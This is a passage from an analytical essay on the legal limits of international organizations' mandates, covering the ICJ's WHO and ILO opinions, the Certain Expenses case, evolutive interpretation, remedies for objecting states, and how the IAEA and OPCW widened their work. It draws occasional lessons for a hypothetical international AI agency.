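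The first answer is more convincing, because the WHO's own experts had described a modest role for it. The second is nearly circular, because Article 2(v) is itself one of the WHO's functions and the dispute was about whether it covers this kind of prevention. Whether using the weapons is legal might affect a government's decision to use them, though not how doctors treat the injured. But the judges had already narrowed prevention to protecting people "in the event of such weapons being used", which includes storing medicines and training doctors but not discouraging governments from using the weapons.

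### How speciality and implied powers fit together

The judges turned to general doctrine only after finding nothing in the text. They stated the principle of speciality, citing the Danube opinion, and then the rule on implied powers, citing the 1949 test. They described implied powers as "subsidiary powers" that an organization may need to achieve its objectives.

The International Court of Justice applied both rules in one sentence. It held that giving the WHO competence over the legality of nuclear weapons would disregard the principle of speciality, because such competence was not a "necessary implication" of the WHO's constitution in light of the purposes its members had assigned to it.

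The two rules therefore work as one test. Speciality ties an organization to the purposes its members chose, and an implied power must be necessary for those purposes. The WHO lost because the judges thought it could do all its health work without a power to address the legality of weapons. Its constitution's silence on the subject was not enough by itself, since the Charter did not mention the 1949 claim or the 1954 staff tribunal either.

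Implied powers are called "subsidiary" because they support a task the organization already has. When the UN claims compensation for the killing of a mediator, it supports a mission it already runs. In the majority's view, a ruling on nuclear weapons would not have supported any existing WHO task and would have given the WHO a new one.

### One agency among many

The International Court of Justice also relied on the WHO's place in the UN system. Under the Charter, the UN has general powers and the specialized agencies have "sectorial" ones. Each agency makes an agreement with the UN, which coordinates the agencies' work through consultation and recommendations. The Court concluded that an agency's constitution has to be interpreted in light of this system. The WHO's responsibilities may be wide, but they are confined to public health and "cannot encroach" on those of other UN bodies. Questions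 about the use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament fall to the UN itself.

The Court supported this by arguing that the idea of a specialized agency would mean almost nothing if an agency could take up the legality of a weapon just by showing that the weapon affects its objectives. Nuclear war would also ruin crops, working conditions and air travel, so the agencies for food, labour and aviation could all make the same claim.

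The argument about the Charter has more force for an AI agency than it had for the WHO, because AI affects so many other fields. An agency that could rule on every subject that AI changes would have something close to general competence. But the argument depends on membership of the UN system, so an AI organization with no agreement with the UN would face only the principle of speciality. Being outside the system may not help it much, since the Court had already concluded that the WHO lacked the power before it considered the UN system.

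### Practice, votes and political support

The WHO's supporters also relied on its past practice. The International Court of Justice found that the documents the Assembly had cited concerned the effects of nuclear weapons, or wider environmental and development issues, but never the legality of using the weapons. The 1993 resolution could not count as practice that established the members' agreement, because some members had opposed it as soon as the subject came up. Isolated passages in older resolutions, such as one on chemical and bacteriological weapons, were not enough either.

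The Court accepted that the WHO regularly takes account of international law. The WHO had helped, for example, to draw up a code of practice on moving radioactive waste across borders. The judges found this unsurprising because the WHO is itself subject to international law, but said that it did not amount to a mandate to decide whether the use of a weapon is legal.

The Court rejected three other arguments for the request. The request contained the words "including the WHO Constitution", but the WHO could not ask about its own constitution "in relation to matters outside the scope of its functions". The majority vote for the request was not enough, since an assembly can follow every procedural rule and still act beyond its powers. The UN General Assembly gave political support by welcoming the request in a resolution, but in the Court's view it did not rule on the WHO's competence and could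 not have ignored the limits in Article 96.

By eleven votes to three, the Court found that it was not able to give the opinion.

On 8 July 1996, the same day it turned down the WHO's request, the International Court of Justice answered a similar question from the General Assembly in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The General Assembly had voted in December 1994, by 78 to 43 with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Under Article 96, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about "any legal question", while other UN organs and the specialized agencies may ask only about legal questions within the scope of their activities. The Court could therefore consider nuclear weapons at the General Assembly's request even though the WHO could not ask about them.

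### Did the judges answer the right question?

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) argued that the majority had misread the request. In his view, the WHO was asking about breaches of international law only so far as they would also breach the WHO constitution, not about the legality of nuclear weapons in general. He agreed that the WHO has to deal with a health disaster whoever caused it. But he argued that if a member's conduct obstructs the WHO's work and also breaches its constitution, the WHO could seek a remedy, so whether a breach has occurred is a question that can arise within its activities.

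He added that the majority had answered the WHO's question while claiming not to. If members had a duty under the WHO constitution not to use weapons that damage health, he reasoned, the WHO would have at least some competence over breaches of that duty. By finding that it had none, the majority implied that there was no such duty, and so answered that a state using nuclear weapons would not breach the WHO constitution.

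The premise of this argument is weak, because a treaty can impose a duty on members without giving the organization any power to police it. Article 75 of the WHO constitution provides a separate procedure for disputes between states over the constitution's meaning, so a state might invoke a duty that the WHO could not. The narrow reading is also hard to accept because the question in the Assembly's resolution sounds like one about the law in general. The Assembly's members wrote that they had disagreed for 48 years about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, and that prevention required clarity on the point.

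Shahabuddeen is more convincing when he says that the majority dismissed the reference to the WHO constitution too lightly. The Court dealt with it in one short paragraph. According to the United Nations' summary of the case, *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, two judges in the majority had related concerns. Judge Oda thought the Court should have paid more attention to the reference. Judge Ranjeva thought the structure of the question was the problem, and that the Court should have said so more explicitly. A request limited to members' duties under the WHO constitution would have followed the legal counsel's advice more closely. It might still have failed, because the majority's wording also excludes questions about an agency's own constitution when they concern a subject outside the agency's functions.

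### Can legality matter to a health agency?

Weeramantry argued that the legality of a weapon does matter to health work. He compared nuclear weapons with a drug that increases the risk of cancer. The WHO would care whether the drug was legal, he argued, because people can obtain a legal drug more easily and the WHO would have to plan accordingly. He saw no logical difference between a drug that causes cancer and a weapon that does. He answered the objection that a desperate government might use the weapon even if it were illegal by saying that a court has to assume that states obey the law.

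But if the WHO could rely on states to obey the law, it could stop preparing for nuclear attacks once a court declared them illegal, and no responsible health authority would do that. The drug comparison also fails on the point that matters most to the majority. A drug's legal status affects how many patients there will be in an ordinary year, but hospitals would have to prepare for a nuclear attack in the same way whether or not it was legal.

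*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (Koroma, 1996) cites the WHO's own study, which estimated that a nuclear war would kill between one million and one billion people, depending on its scale, and injure as many. About 80 per cent of doctors, nurses and other health workers would be among the casualties. Since treatment would hardly be feasible, Koroma argued, a health agency has to try to prevent the disaster, and the WHO deals mainly in preventive medicine. He wrote that to place such matters outside its competence "borders on the unreal and smacks of cynicism".

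The best reply to Koroma is that the WHO can contribute to prevention by telling the world what a nuclear war would do, and the majority left it free to do so. This reply is incomplete because a ruling that nuclear weapons are unlawful might also help to prevent their use. Legality is therefore not as immaterial to health as the majority claimed. The majority also argued that the UN, not the WHO, deals with armaments and the use of force. On prevention, the ruling relies more on this division of work within the UN system than on medicine.

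Weeramantry also challenged that division, arguing that speciality does not rule out overlap. Ventilation on aircraft concerns both the WHO and the International Civil Aviation Organization, and patents on medicines concern both the WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization. In his view, UN bodies were not designed as "neatly dovetailing components".

The majority could agree with nearly all of this. It had itself accepted an overlap by letting the WHO work on the health effects of weapons that the UN regulates. In each of his examples, an agency handles its own side of a shared problem. He and the majority disagreed about whether the legality of a weapon has a health side. His account of overlap still shows drafters that an agency doesn't lose a subject merely because another body also works on it.

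### Did the Court depart from its earlier opinions?

Koroma called the refusal unprecedented and at odds with the Court's earlier opinions, in which only "compelling reasons" could justify declining a request. He wondered whether the judges had denied jurisdiction to avoid an embarrassing decision. That suspicion is hard to sustain, because they answered the General Assembly's broader question on the same day. The "compelling reasons" test applies only once the Court has jurisdiction, which it found it lacked here. The Court had never refused an agency before, but no earlier agency request had been like this one. According to the United Nations summary, Judge Oda noted that specialized agencies had requested opinions in only three earlier cases, all on legal questions that arose from their own activities.

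The legal scholar Dapo Akande makes a broader criticism in *The Competence of International Organizations and the Advisory Jurisdiction* (1998). He argues that an organization's implied powers cover any action that aims to fulfil its purposes and would make it more effective. Knowing whether a hazard is lawful could help the WHO campaign against it, so on this test the WHO should have succeeded. The ruling would then depart from the earlier cases, in which the Court had interpreted an organization's needs generously.

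The criticism is strong if the opinion is compared with how the Court applied its test in 1949 and 1954. The UN could have managed without either of the powers the Court upheld in those cases. If "essential" meant only "useful for doing the job properly" there, the Court applied a stricter standard to the WHO.

One reply is that the earlier opinions concerned the UN, whose purposes are much broader than health, and dealt with the protection and treatment of its own agents and staff. The 1996 opinion also had a precedent from 1922, when the judges let the ILO protect farm workers but not promote agricultural production, which is much the same distinction between aspects of one subject. But the 1922 judges also let the ILO consider production where its work for labour required it, and Akande could say that the WHO likewise needed to consider legality to prevent disease. The disagreement is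 about whether a power has to be necessary or only helpful, and the 1996 judges did not say how strictly they meant "necessary".

### What an agency may do and what it may ask

Formally, the 1996 opinion decided only what the WHO could ask. The judges found that they could not give the advisory opinion it had requested. They did not annul any WHO programme or forbid WHO officials to discuss the law.

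The International Court of Justice held that the WHO had no competence to address the legality of nuclear weapons "and thus in turn" no competence to ask about it. Weeramantry reports that France had argued along these lines, saying that the WHO could no more ask the question than declare a weapon unlawful itself. The Court treated "activities" and "competence" as equivalent, so whether an agency may request an opinion depends on what it may do. A WHO resolution that declared a particular use of nuclear weapons illegal would therefore conflict with the Court's reasoning, although no judge has ruled on one.

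Weeramantry thought it should be easier for an organization to request an advisory opinion. He argued that the WHO wanted information, not a part in deciding between war and peace, and that an organization may need legal advice most when it is unsure where its mandate ends. He also found it odd that the majority had to interpret the WHO constitution to decide that the question fell outside the WHO's functions, since that interpretation was part of what the WHO had requested. Even a request that the Court refuses can therefore give an agency a detailed ruling on its mandate.

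The opinion does not settle whether the WHO may go beyond studying a hazard but stop short of declaring it illegal, for example by calling for a ban. Weeramantry pointed to a 1970 WHO resolution that called for a rapid ban on developing, producing and stockpiling chemical and bacteriological weapons. As far as he could tell from the material before the Court, nobody had objected that such steps were beyond the WHO's mandate. Calling for a new ban goes at least as far into arms control as asking what the existing law says. Yet the majority did not call such resolutions unlawful, and said only that isolated passages did not establish a practice of deciding legality. An AI agency could rely on the opinion to study what a military AI system does to civilians, if that falls within its purpose. The opinion gives little support for ruling that a state had used the system illegally, and no clear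 answer on whether the agency may recommend a ban.

### The WHO and nuclear war since 1996

The WHO may still study the health effects of nuclear war, and its members recently asked it to do so again. Fletcher (2025), in *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts*, reports that in May 2025 the World Health Assembly voted 84 to 14, with 28 abstentions, for a new assessment of the effects of nuclear war on public health. The WHO had published reports on the subject in 1983, 1987 and 1993.

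Russia and North Korea led the opposition, and Britain, France and ten other European states also voted against. The British delegate, who spoke for about 16 European states, said the WHO was short of money and the study would duplicate one that the UN General Assembly had ordered in 2024. India abstained and doubted that the WHO was "the relevant forum". WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus replied that the WHO had done such work before and would cooperate with other UN bodies to keep costs down. Chuck Johnson of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War said the WHO study would cover public health more broadly than the UN's.

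These objections concern cost, duplication and the choice of forum. They resemble, but differ from, the Court's argument about the division of work within the UN system. The 1996 opinion expressly allows the WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, so it offers little basis for calling the new study ultra vires. An organization can be competent to do something its members consider a waste of money, and the members can vote on whether to do it.

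### The ILO's question about strikes, 2026

Thirty years later the Court applied the same three conditions to a request from the ILO and found them easily met. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body had asked whether Convention No. 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association, protects the right to strike. Employers' and workers' representatives had disagreed about this for years. The Court answered on 21 May 2026 in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*.

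The Court cited the 1996 opinion for the three conditions and for the rule that an organization's constitution is the first place to look for the scope of its activities. It did not mention the principle of speciality or implied powers in its reasoning on jurisdiction, and did not need to, because the ILO's constitution provides for international labour standards. The ILO has developed these standards since 1919 and counts Convention No. 87 among its ten fundamental conventions. The Court held that a question about the convention's meaning "undoubtedly" fell within the ILO's activities.

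The reasoning from 1996 would lead to the same result. ILO committees examine whether states comply with its conventions, so they need to know whether Convention No. 87 covers strikes before they can criticize a state for banning them. The answer changes what the ILO does, whereas the majority in 1996 believed that an answer on nuclear weapons would change nothing in the WHO's health work. Article 37 of the ILO constitution also refers any question about the meaning of the constitution or of an ILO convention to the International Court of Justice. One participant urged the Court not to answer, arguing that employers and workers should settle their dispute within the ILO, but the judges found no compelling reason to refuse.

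The judges then held that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, although it never mentions strikes. The convention gives workers' organizations the right to organize their "activities", and the judges found that the ordinary meaning of that word can include a strike. They did not decide what the right covers in detail or what conditions states may attach to it. Their finding concerned a right under a convention between states and did not give the ILO a new implied power.

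A significant majority of the states that had joined the convention accepted the ILO supervisory bodies' view that it protects strikes, but some disputed it. The International Court of Justice held that this opposition prevented the practice from establishing the parties' agreement, much as opposition within the Assembly had counted against the WHO in 1996. The Court still used the disputed practice as supplementary evidence to confirm a meaning it had already reached from the text. If judges treated a founding treaty the same way, an agency could use a long but contested practice to support a reading that the text already allows. The WHO had no such reading, because the judges had found that its constitution did not extend to the legality of weapons.

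## Who decides whether an organization has gone too far

The International Court of Justice could rule on the WHO's mandate in 1996 only because the WHO had asked it a question. Most disputes about a mandate never reach a court. An organization's own organs interpret its founding treaty whenever they adopt a budget or start a programme, and their interpretation stands unless the members, or occasionally judges, reject it.

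### Why the UN Charter names no final interpreter

The states that drafted the UN Charter at San Francisco in 1945 considered giving one body final authority to interpret it, but decided against doing so. Arsanjani's *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes* describes Belgium's failed proposals. Belgium suggested that the Court should settle disagreements between UN organs, and that the General Assembly should have "sovereign competence" to interpret the Charter. It also wanted any state in a dispute before the Security Council to be able to ask the Court whether the Council was infringing that state's essential rights. All five future permanent members of the Council opposed this last proposal. The Soviet delegate objected that the Council might become a defendant before the Court, and Belgium withdrew the proposal.

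The conference's legal committee accepted instead that each organ would interpret the parts of the Charter that concerned its own work. If two organs disagreed, they could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, appoint a committee of jurists or hold a joint conference. An interpretation that was not "generally acceptable" would not be binding, and states that wanted an authoritative one could amend the Charter. The committee did not say who would judge whether an interpretation was generally acceptable.

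### The bill for two peacekeeping forces

This arrangement came under strain when the UN began deploying troops. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the General Assembly set up a force to supervise a ceasefire in Egypt. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized military assistance to the government of the Congo. The Assembly divided much of the cost among all members, including $48.5 million for the Congo operation in 1960 and $100 million for the first ten months of 1961. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either operation, and France refused to pay for the Congo operation.

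Article 17 of the Charter requires members to bear "the expenses of the Organization" in the shares the Assembly sets. In December 1961 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the peacekeeping costs were such expenses. The Court answered yes, by nine votes to five, in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962).

The main objection was that the wrong organ had acted. Objectors argued that only the Security Council could act to maintain peace, so the Assembly could not make members pay for such action. The Court replied that the Charter gives the Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace. Only the Council can order coercive action against a state, but the Assembly may organize peacekeeping if the states concerned agree, and Egypt had agreed. The Council itself had authorized the Congo operation, but objectors complained that the Secretary-General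 had chosen which states sent troops, a decision they thought belonged to the Council. The Court answered that the Council had repeatedly approved the Secretary-General's actions without a dissenting vote.

Other objectors argued that "expenses" meant only administrative costs, such as salaries and buildings. The judges pointed out that the same article refers to "administrative budgets" for the specialized agencies, so the drafters would have written "administrative" for the UN's own budget too if they had meant to limit it that way. The judges also relied on practice, since the UN's budget had always included other items, such as technical assistance, and the Assembly had provided every year since 1947 for unforeseen costs of keeping the peace.

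The last major argument relied on Article 43, under which members are supposed to agree in advance with the Security Council on the troops they will supply. Objectors said only those agreements could settle who paid. The International Court of Justice held that Article 43 did not apply, because neither force was taking enforcement action against a state. It added that the Charter could not have left the Council "impotent" in an emergency just because states had not made the agreements.

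### The presumption that an act is lawful

The opinion's test of the UN's powers matters for other organizations too. The judges accepted that money spent for a purpose other than the UN's would not be a UN expense. But where the UN can reasonably claim that an action was appropriate for one of its stated purposes, "the presumption is that such action is not ultra vires". A state that objects therefore has to show that the UN exceeded its powers.

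The judges based this presumption on the lack of any UN procedure, of the kind common in national legal systems, for testing the validity of the organization's acts. In 1945 the drafters of the UN Charter had rejected proposals to give the Court final authority, so each organ had to determine its own jurisdiction, "in the first place at least". That wording allows for later correction, but the judges did not say who could make it.

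The presumption protects the UN more than it would protect a technical agency. The UN's purposes include peace, human rights and economic cooperation, so it can connect almost any activity to one of them. The presumption could apply to far fewer activities of an agency whose only purpose under its treaty is to assess the safety of AI systems.

The presumption also seems to conflict with the 1996 opinion, in which the Court held that a procedurally correct majority vote does not by itself bring an act within an organization's powers. The two opinions are compatible if an objector can rebut the presumption. The 1996 case also differed because the Court's own jurisdiction depended on the WHO's competence. An AI agency can expect its members to start from the presumption in everyday work, but the presumption probably won't help much once judges have to decide whether a subject falls within the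 agency's mandate.

### How practice can change a mandate without an amendment

Formal amendment is slow. Changes to the UN Charter, for example, need ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Organizations more often change their practice and rely on members to accept the change. The International Law Commission (2018), a UN body of legal experts, set out how such practice affects the meaning of a founding treaty. The UN General Assembly welcomed its conclusions, which are not a treaty.

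Practice carries the most weight when it shows that all the parties agree. Practice by only some members, or by the organization alone, is weaker evidence.

The treaty called Europe's currency the "ecu", but in 1995 the governments of all fifteen EU states, who were all the parties, agreed to call it the euro. They declared this the definitive interpretation of the treaty, without amending the text.

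The voting rule in the UN Security Council changed more gradually. Article 27 of the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important decisions, which sounds as if all five must vote in favour, but for many years the Council adopted resolutions even when a permanent member abstained. In 1971 the International Court of Justice upheld this practice because the Council had followed it consistently and UN members had generally accepted it. In both cases the members changed how a treaty worked, but neither change gave an organization a new field of activity.

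The International Law Commission also considered whether practice can amend a treaty as well as interpret it. At the Vienna conference on the law of treaties, states voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article that would have allowed this. The Commission concluded that states and courts have not generally recognized such a power. It acknowledged that the line between interpreting and amending a treaty can be hard to draw, and that the International Court of Justice has sometimes relied on practice to reach a reading that is hard to reconcile with the text. An agency that wants to widen its work therefore has reason to describe the change as an interpretation.

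The Commission added that an organization's practice counts only if the organization acted within its competence. An agency whose competence is disputed would therefore have to prove that competence before it could rely on its practice. Arsanjani sees a circularity that favours the organization, because the Vienna Convention gives way to an organization's own rules and established practice. Since these can keep changing, the law sets no fixed outer limit, and in her view the real limits lie in world politics. Both problems become less serious if an interpreter also looks at how the members reacted to what the organization did, because the states that made the treaty can agree on what it means.

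### How much agreement is enough

The Institute of International Law's *Limits to Evolutive Interpretation of the Constituent Instruments of the Organizations* (2021) bases a second presumption on members' agreement. Arsanjani had prepared her study for the Institute, an association of leading international lawyers. In *Considerations on Limits to Dynamic / Evolutive Interpretation of Constituent Instruments*, Lankosz (2021), a member of the Institute, explains that its resolutions are not binding but are evidence of expert opinion. Lankosz also notes that the title of the Institute's text began as a question about whether limits exist and became a statement that they do.

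The Institute defines "evolutive interpretation" as reading a founding treaty to meet an organization's perceived needs in ways consistent with its object, purpose and functions. The resolution allows organizations in the UN system to do this to meet current challenges and fill unforeseen gaps, but they must pay due regard to the functions of other organizations, much as the Court required of the WHO in 1996. Under paragraph 7, others should presume that an interpretation is valid and within the organization's powers if there is "general agreement among the membership" on it, unless the founding treaty provides otherwise.

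A controversial act can satisfy the 1962 presumption, which depends on whether the act serves a stated purpose, and still fail paragraph 7, which depends on whether the members agree. This may well have been true of the two peacekeeping forces while France and the Soviet Union were refusing to pay.

Paragraph 7 nearly reverses the 1945 rule. The San Francisco committee said that an interpretation without general acceptance is not binding. Arsanjani cites the scholar Louis Sohn, who observed that practice had reversed this, so that an interpretation with general acceptance is binding. The second rule does not follow from the first, since general acceptance might be necessary but not sufficient. The Institute was more careful than Sohn because it adopted only a presumption, which a state can rebut by proving that the interpretation contradicts the treaty.

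The resolution does not define "general agreement", so it is unclear whether a contested majority vote would qualify. Arsanjani's study supports a fairly low threshold. She argues that unanimity is unnecessary, and that UN interpretations have succeeded with consensus or the consent of a majority that included many of the permanent members. The International Law Commission collected court rulings that suggest a higher threshold. One is the 1996 finding that the WHO's contested resolution did not show agreement among its members. In its 2014 whaling judgment, the International Court of Justice refused to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions as an agreement on the whaling treaty's meaning because some parties, notably Japan, had not supported them.

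Those rulings applied the Vienna Convention, which requires the agreement of the parties, so they do not settle what the Institute meant by a "general" agreement. But if winning a vote were enough, paragraph 7 would add nothing to an organization's ordinary voting rules. The better reading is that an interpretation can stand despite a few objections, but not if a substantial group opposes it. Suppose an AI agency's assembly votes 60 to 35 that its function of assessing risks lets it order companies to hand over their models. That vote would not show general agreement, though a vote of 140 to 2 probably would. The 82 to 24 vote by which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons took on a new task in 2018 is harder to classify, because most of its members did not vote in favour.

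Counting votes can also overstate agreement. *Treaties of a Particular Type* (2016) cites the scholar José Alvarez's warning that states may stay silent because they lack information, cannot afford a challenge or fear offending a powerful government. Even a decision by consensus may hide disagreement. In 2002 the president of a conference on the biodiversity convention declared that a set of guiding principles had been adopted, although Australia had formally objected. The UN's legal counsel later advised that a state can join a consensus without accepting the text.

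A contested vote can still have some value, and it may gain more with time. In 2004 the Court considered whether the General Assembly could act on a matter that the Security Council was also handling. It referred to a 1961 resolution that had passed by 60 votes to 16 with 23 abstentions, and found that the Assembly's practice had evolved and that members had come to accept it. A member that stops objecting after losing the first vote may therefore help create the agreement that was missing.

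### What an objecting state can do

A state's easiest remedy is to protest. It can vote against the decision, explain that it considers the act ultra vires, and repeat the objection whenever the organization relies on the decision. The organization can still act, but a protest makes it harder for anyone to claim later that all the members agreed. A state that stays silent may be taken to have consented. In a 2015 case about the European Schools, the European Union's highest court treated the parties' failure to challenge a practice as tacit agreement to it.

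A state cannot request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice by itself. It has to persuade a majority in an organ or agency with authority to ask, so the states that supported the disputed act can usually block the request. Arsanjani concludes that this form of review takes place only with the organization's consent. The majority can also influence what the judges consider. In 1961 France proposed an amendment to ask the Court whether the Assembly had decided on the peacekeeping expenditure in conformity with the Charter, but the Assembly rejected it. The Court said that the rejection did not prevent it from considering the point. Judge Spiropoulos, who voted with the Court's majority, disagreed. He thought the Assembly had shown that it did not want judges to review the operations, and he gave no opinion on whether they were lawful.

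Some founding treaties let a single state start a case. Under the 1944 convention on civil aviation, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization decides certain disputes between members, and the losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice. In 1971 Pakistan complained to the Council that India had closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. India argued that the Council had no jurisdiction, and appealed when the Council disagreed. The Court found against India in 1972, but India had obtained a ruling on the Council's powers without needing any other member's vote. Other treaties keep the decision inside the organization. At the International Monetary Fund, the executive board decides what the founding treaty means, and a member that disagrees can appeal only to the board of governors.

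Without a dispute clause, one member can sue another only if both have accepted the Court's jurisdiction in some other way. A member cannot sue the organization there, because only states can be parties to the Court's contentious cases. If an AI agency ordered a company to hand over a model, the company could not bring a case there either and would need a government to take up its complaint.

A state can also refuse to comply, arguing that an ultra vires decision creates no obligation. This can work because few organizations can force a state to obey. But the state is judging its own case, and if its legal argument is wrong, it has broken the treaty. The 1962 presumption makes that argument harder to win. The 1945 statement about interpretations that are not generally acceptable helps the state only if many other members object too.

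Withholding money puts more pressure on the organization. The 1962 opinion did not end the French and Soviet refusals to pay, partly because an advisory opinion does not bind states. The judges had also decided only whether the costs were expenses of the UN, not what each member owed. *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice* agreed with the result but took the view that guidance that left out such matters would be less useful.

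Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose debt reaches two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. By 1964 the Soviet Union had reached that limit and France was close. The United States wanted the Assembly to apply the rule, but delegates avoided a confrontation by holding almost no votes in the 1964–65 session. In August 1965 the United States dropped its demand and reserved the right to withhold money itself in future. The Soviet Union and France kept their votes without paying, even though they had lost the legal argument. A smaller contributor could not have expected the same result, because the UN could more easily have managed without it.

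Finally, a state can leave. Many founding treaties allow this after a period of notice. Where a treaty says nothing, the Vienna Convention permits withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the UN and came back the following year, and the UN treated it as having been absent rather than as having withdrawn. Leaving frees a state from later decisions, but it also loses its vote and its chance to oppose the next extension of the mandate. Its departure does not make the disputed act unlawful for the members that stay.

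### What happens to an act beyond the organization's powers

Lawyers disagree on the legal effect of an ultra vires act. Some hold that the act is void from the start, so every state may ignore it. This would protect members from an organization that exceeds its mandate, but it would also let each member decide for itself which decisions to obey. Others hold that the act stands until a competent body sets it aside. This gives more certainty, but in an organization without such a body, an unlawful act could stand indefinitely.

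In 1962 the International Court of Justice said that if the wrong organ carries out a task that belongs to the organization, the act is irregular internally but may still bind the organization in its dealings with outsiders. For example, a company that supplied food to a UN force should still be paid even if the General Assembly approved a mission that only the Security Council had the power to approve. The Court did not explain what outsiders could claim if the whole organization had acted outside its purposes.

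Two years earlier the Court had left a similar gap. The treaty of what is now the International Maritime Organization reserved at least eight of the fourteen seats on its safety committee for the "largest ship-owning nations". Members had not elected Liberia or Panama, although both had very large registered fleets. The Court advised that the committee's membership did not comply with the treaty, but it did not say whether the committee's decisions were void. The organization then elected a new committee and confirmed what the old one had done.

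Confirmation worked there because the organization had the power to do what the committee had done, and the only error was in the choice of members. If an AI agency had no power to ban a model, its assembly could not create that power by voting a second time. If a company had already withdrawn the model to comply, there would be no settled rule on whether the ban had ever had legal effect.

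## How organizations have widened their work in practice

Inspection bodies tend to reach the limits of their mandates early, because they have to enter places and report on things that governments would rather hide. Two of them each discovered during a crisis that they lacked a power they needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, asked each state individually for new authority. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, took on a new task by majority vote.

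### The IAEA after Iraq

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but until the 1990s inspectors concentrated on what the state had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while such an agreement was in force. The IAEA concluded from this, and from later events in North Korea, that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities.

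The IAEA arguably already had this function, since the agreements covered all nuclear material, but their routine inspection clauses dealt mainly with declared sites. Its secretariat was cautious and sorted its proposals by the legal authority each one needed. The agency could instead have used the reasoning of the 1949 opinion on injured UN agents to claim that a right to search beyond declared sites was essential to its duties.

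The work began in 1993 and was meant to take two years, hence the name "Programme 93+2". In June 1995 the secretariat presented its proposals in two parts to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that supervises the IAEA's work. Part 1 contained measures that the secretariat thought existing agreements allowed. According to the IAEA, they included earlier information on the design of nuclear facilities, environmental sampling and satellite imagery.

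These measures did not require inspectors to go anywhere new. To take an environmental sample, an inspector wipes a surface in a building that the agreement already lets inspectors enter, and a laboratory looks for traces of nuclear material that do not match the state's declaration. Sampling makes an existing power of inspection more effective, so it would probably pass even Judge Hackworth's strict test, under which an implied power must follow from an express one. Inspectors can use satellite images without entering the state's territory.

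Part 2 went further. States would have to provide information about every part of their nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and give inspectors access to it. The secretariat advised that these measures needed additional legal authority.

The division rested on the secretariat's own legal opinion, and some governments had doubts even about Part 1. The IAEA reported in 1996 that the Board had "noted" the plan to proceed with Part 1, on the understanding that consultations would clarify members' concerns and settle the practical arrangements. By noting the plan, the Board let the work start without a formal ruling on whether the secretariat had read the agreements correctly.

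Part 2 took longer. In December 1995 the Director General gave the Board a draft protocol, which, according to the IAEA's later record, the Board treated as one step in a process of consultation. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the main issues through Committee 24, the IAEA committee that worked on the text in 1996 and 1997. The Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

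The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* is a template and binds no state. Each state concludes its own protocol with the IAEA, and that protocol adds what the IAEA calls "complementary inspection authority" to the state's existing agreement. The model's foreword requires a protocol with a state that has a comprehensive agreement to contain all of the model's measures. Such a state can refuse the protocol but cannot accept only parts of it.

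By the mid-2020s about 140 states had a protocol in force, but Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, did not. Iran signed one in 2003 and applied it for two periods without ratifying it, the second ending in February 2021. Because each state decides whether to accept a protocol, there can be gaps in the places where inspectors most want to look.

Asking for consent was still the safer legal course, because even under Seyersted's theory an organization has no right of entry without a special grant. It was also more practical, because an inspector who claims an implied right to enter a site still needs the cooperation of whoever controls it.

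### The OPCW's vote on chemical attacks in Syria

During the Syrian civil war, the OPCW could not identify chemical attackers on its own. Its Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. Identifying the attackers was the task of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN Security Council created in 2015 and the UN and the OPCW ran together. In October 2017 Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate.

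Eleven states then requested a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a seat. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018), 152 states attended on 26 and 27 June 2018. Britain proposed the decision with 30 other states supporting it. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, but none won more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted the British text by 82 votes to 24, and the research institute SIPRI records 26 abstentions.

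If members cannot reach consensus, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The proposal won 77 per cent of those votes, but only 42 per cent of the OPCW's 193 members supported it. Its opponents included India, South Africa, the Philippines and Botswana as well as Russia, China, Iran and Syria. The opposition went beyond a single bloc, since India and Botswana had each helped to defeat at least one of the amendments.

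The OPCW's members gave it two new tasks in a 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*. The first was for the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that use was certain or likely and the Joint Investigative Mechanism had issued no report. The second extends beyond Syria and lets the Director-General provide experts to identify those responsible when any member investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory asks for help.

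### The treaty articles behind the decision

The decision does not mention implied powers. Its preamble lists provisions of the Convention that, taken together, are meant to support the new task:

- Article VIII(19) lets the Conference take decisions on any matter related to the Convention that a member raises.
- Article VIII(20) requires the Conference to oversee the Convention's implementation and review compliance, and to act in order to promote its object and purpose.
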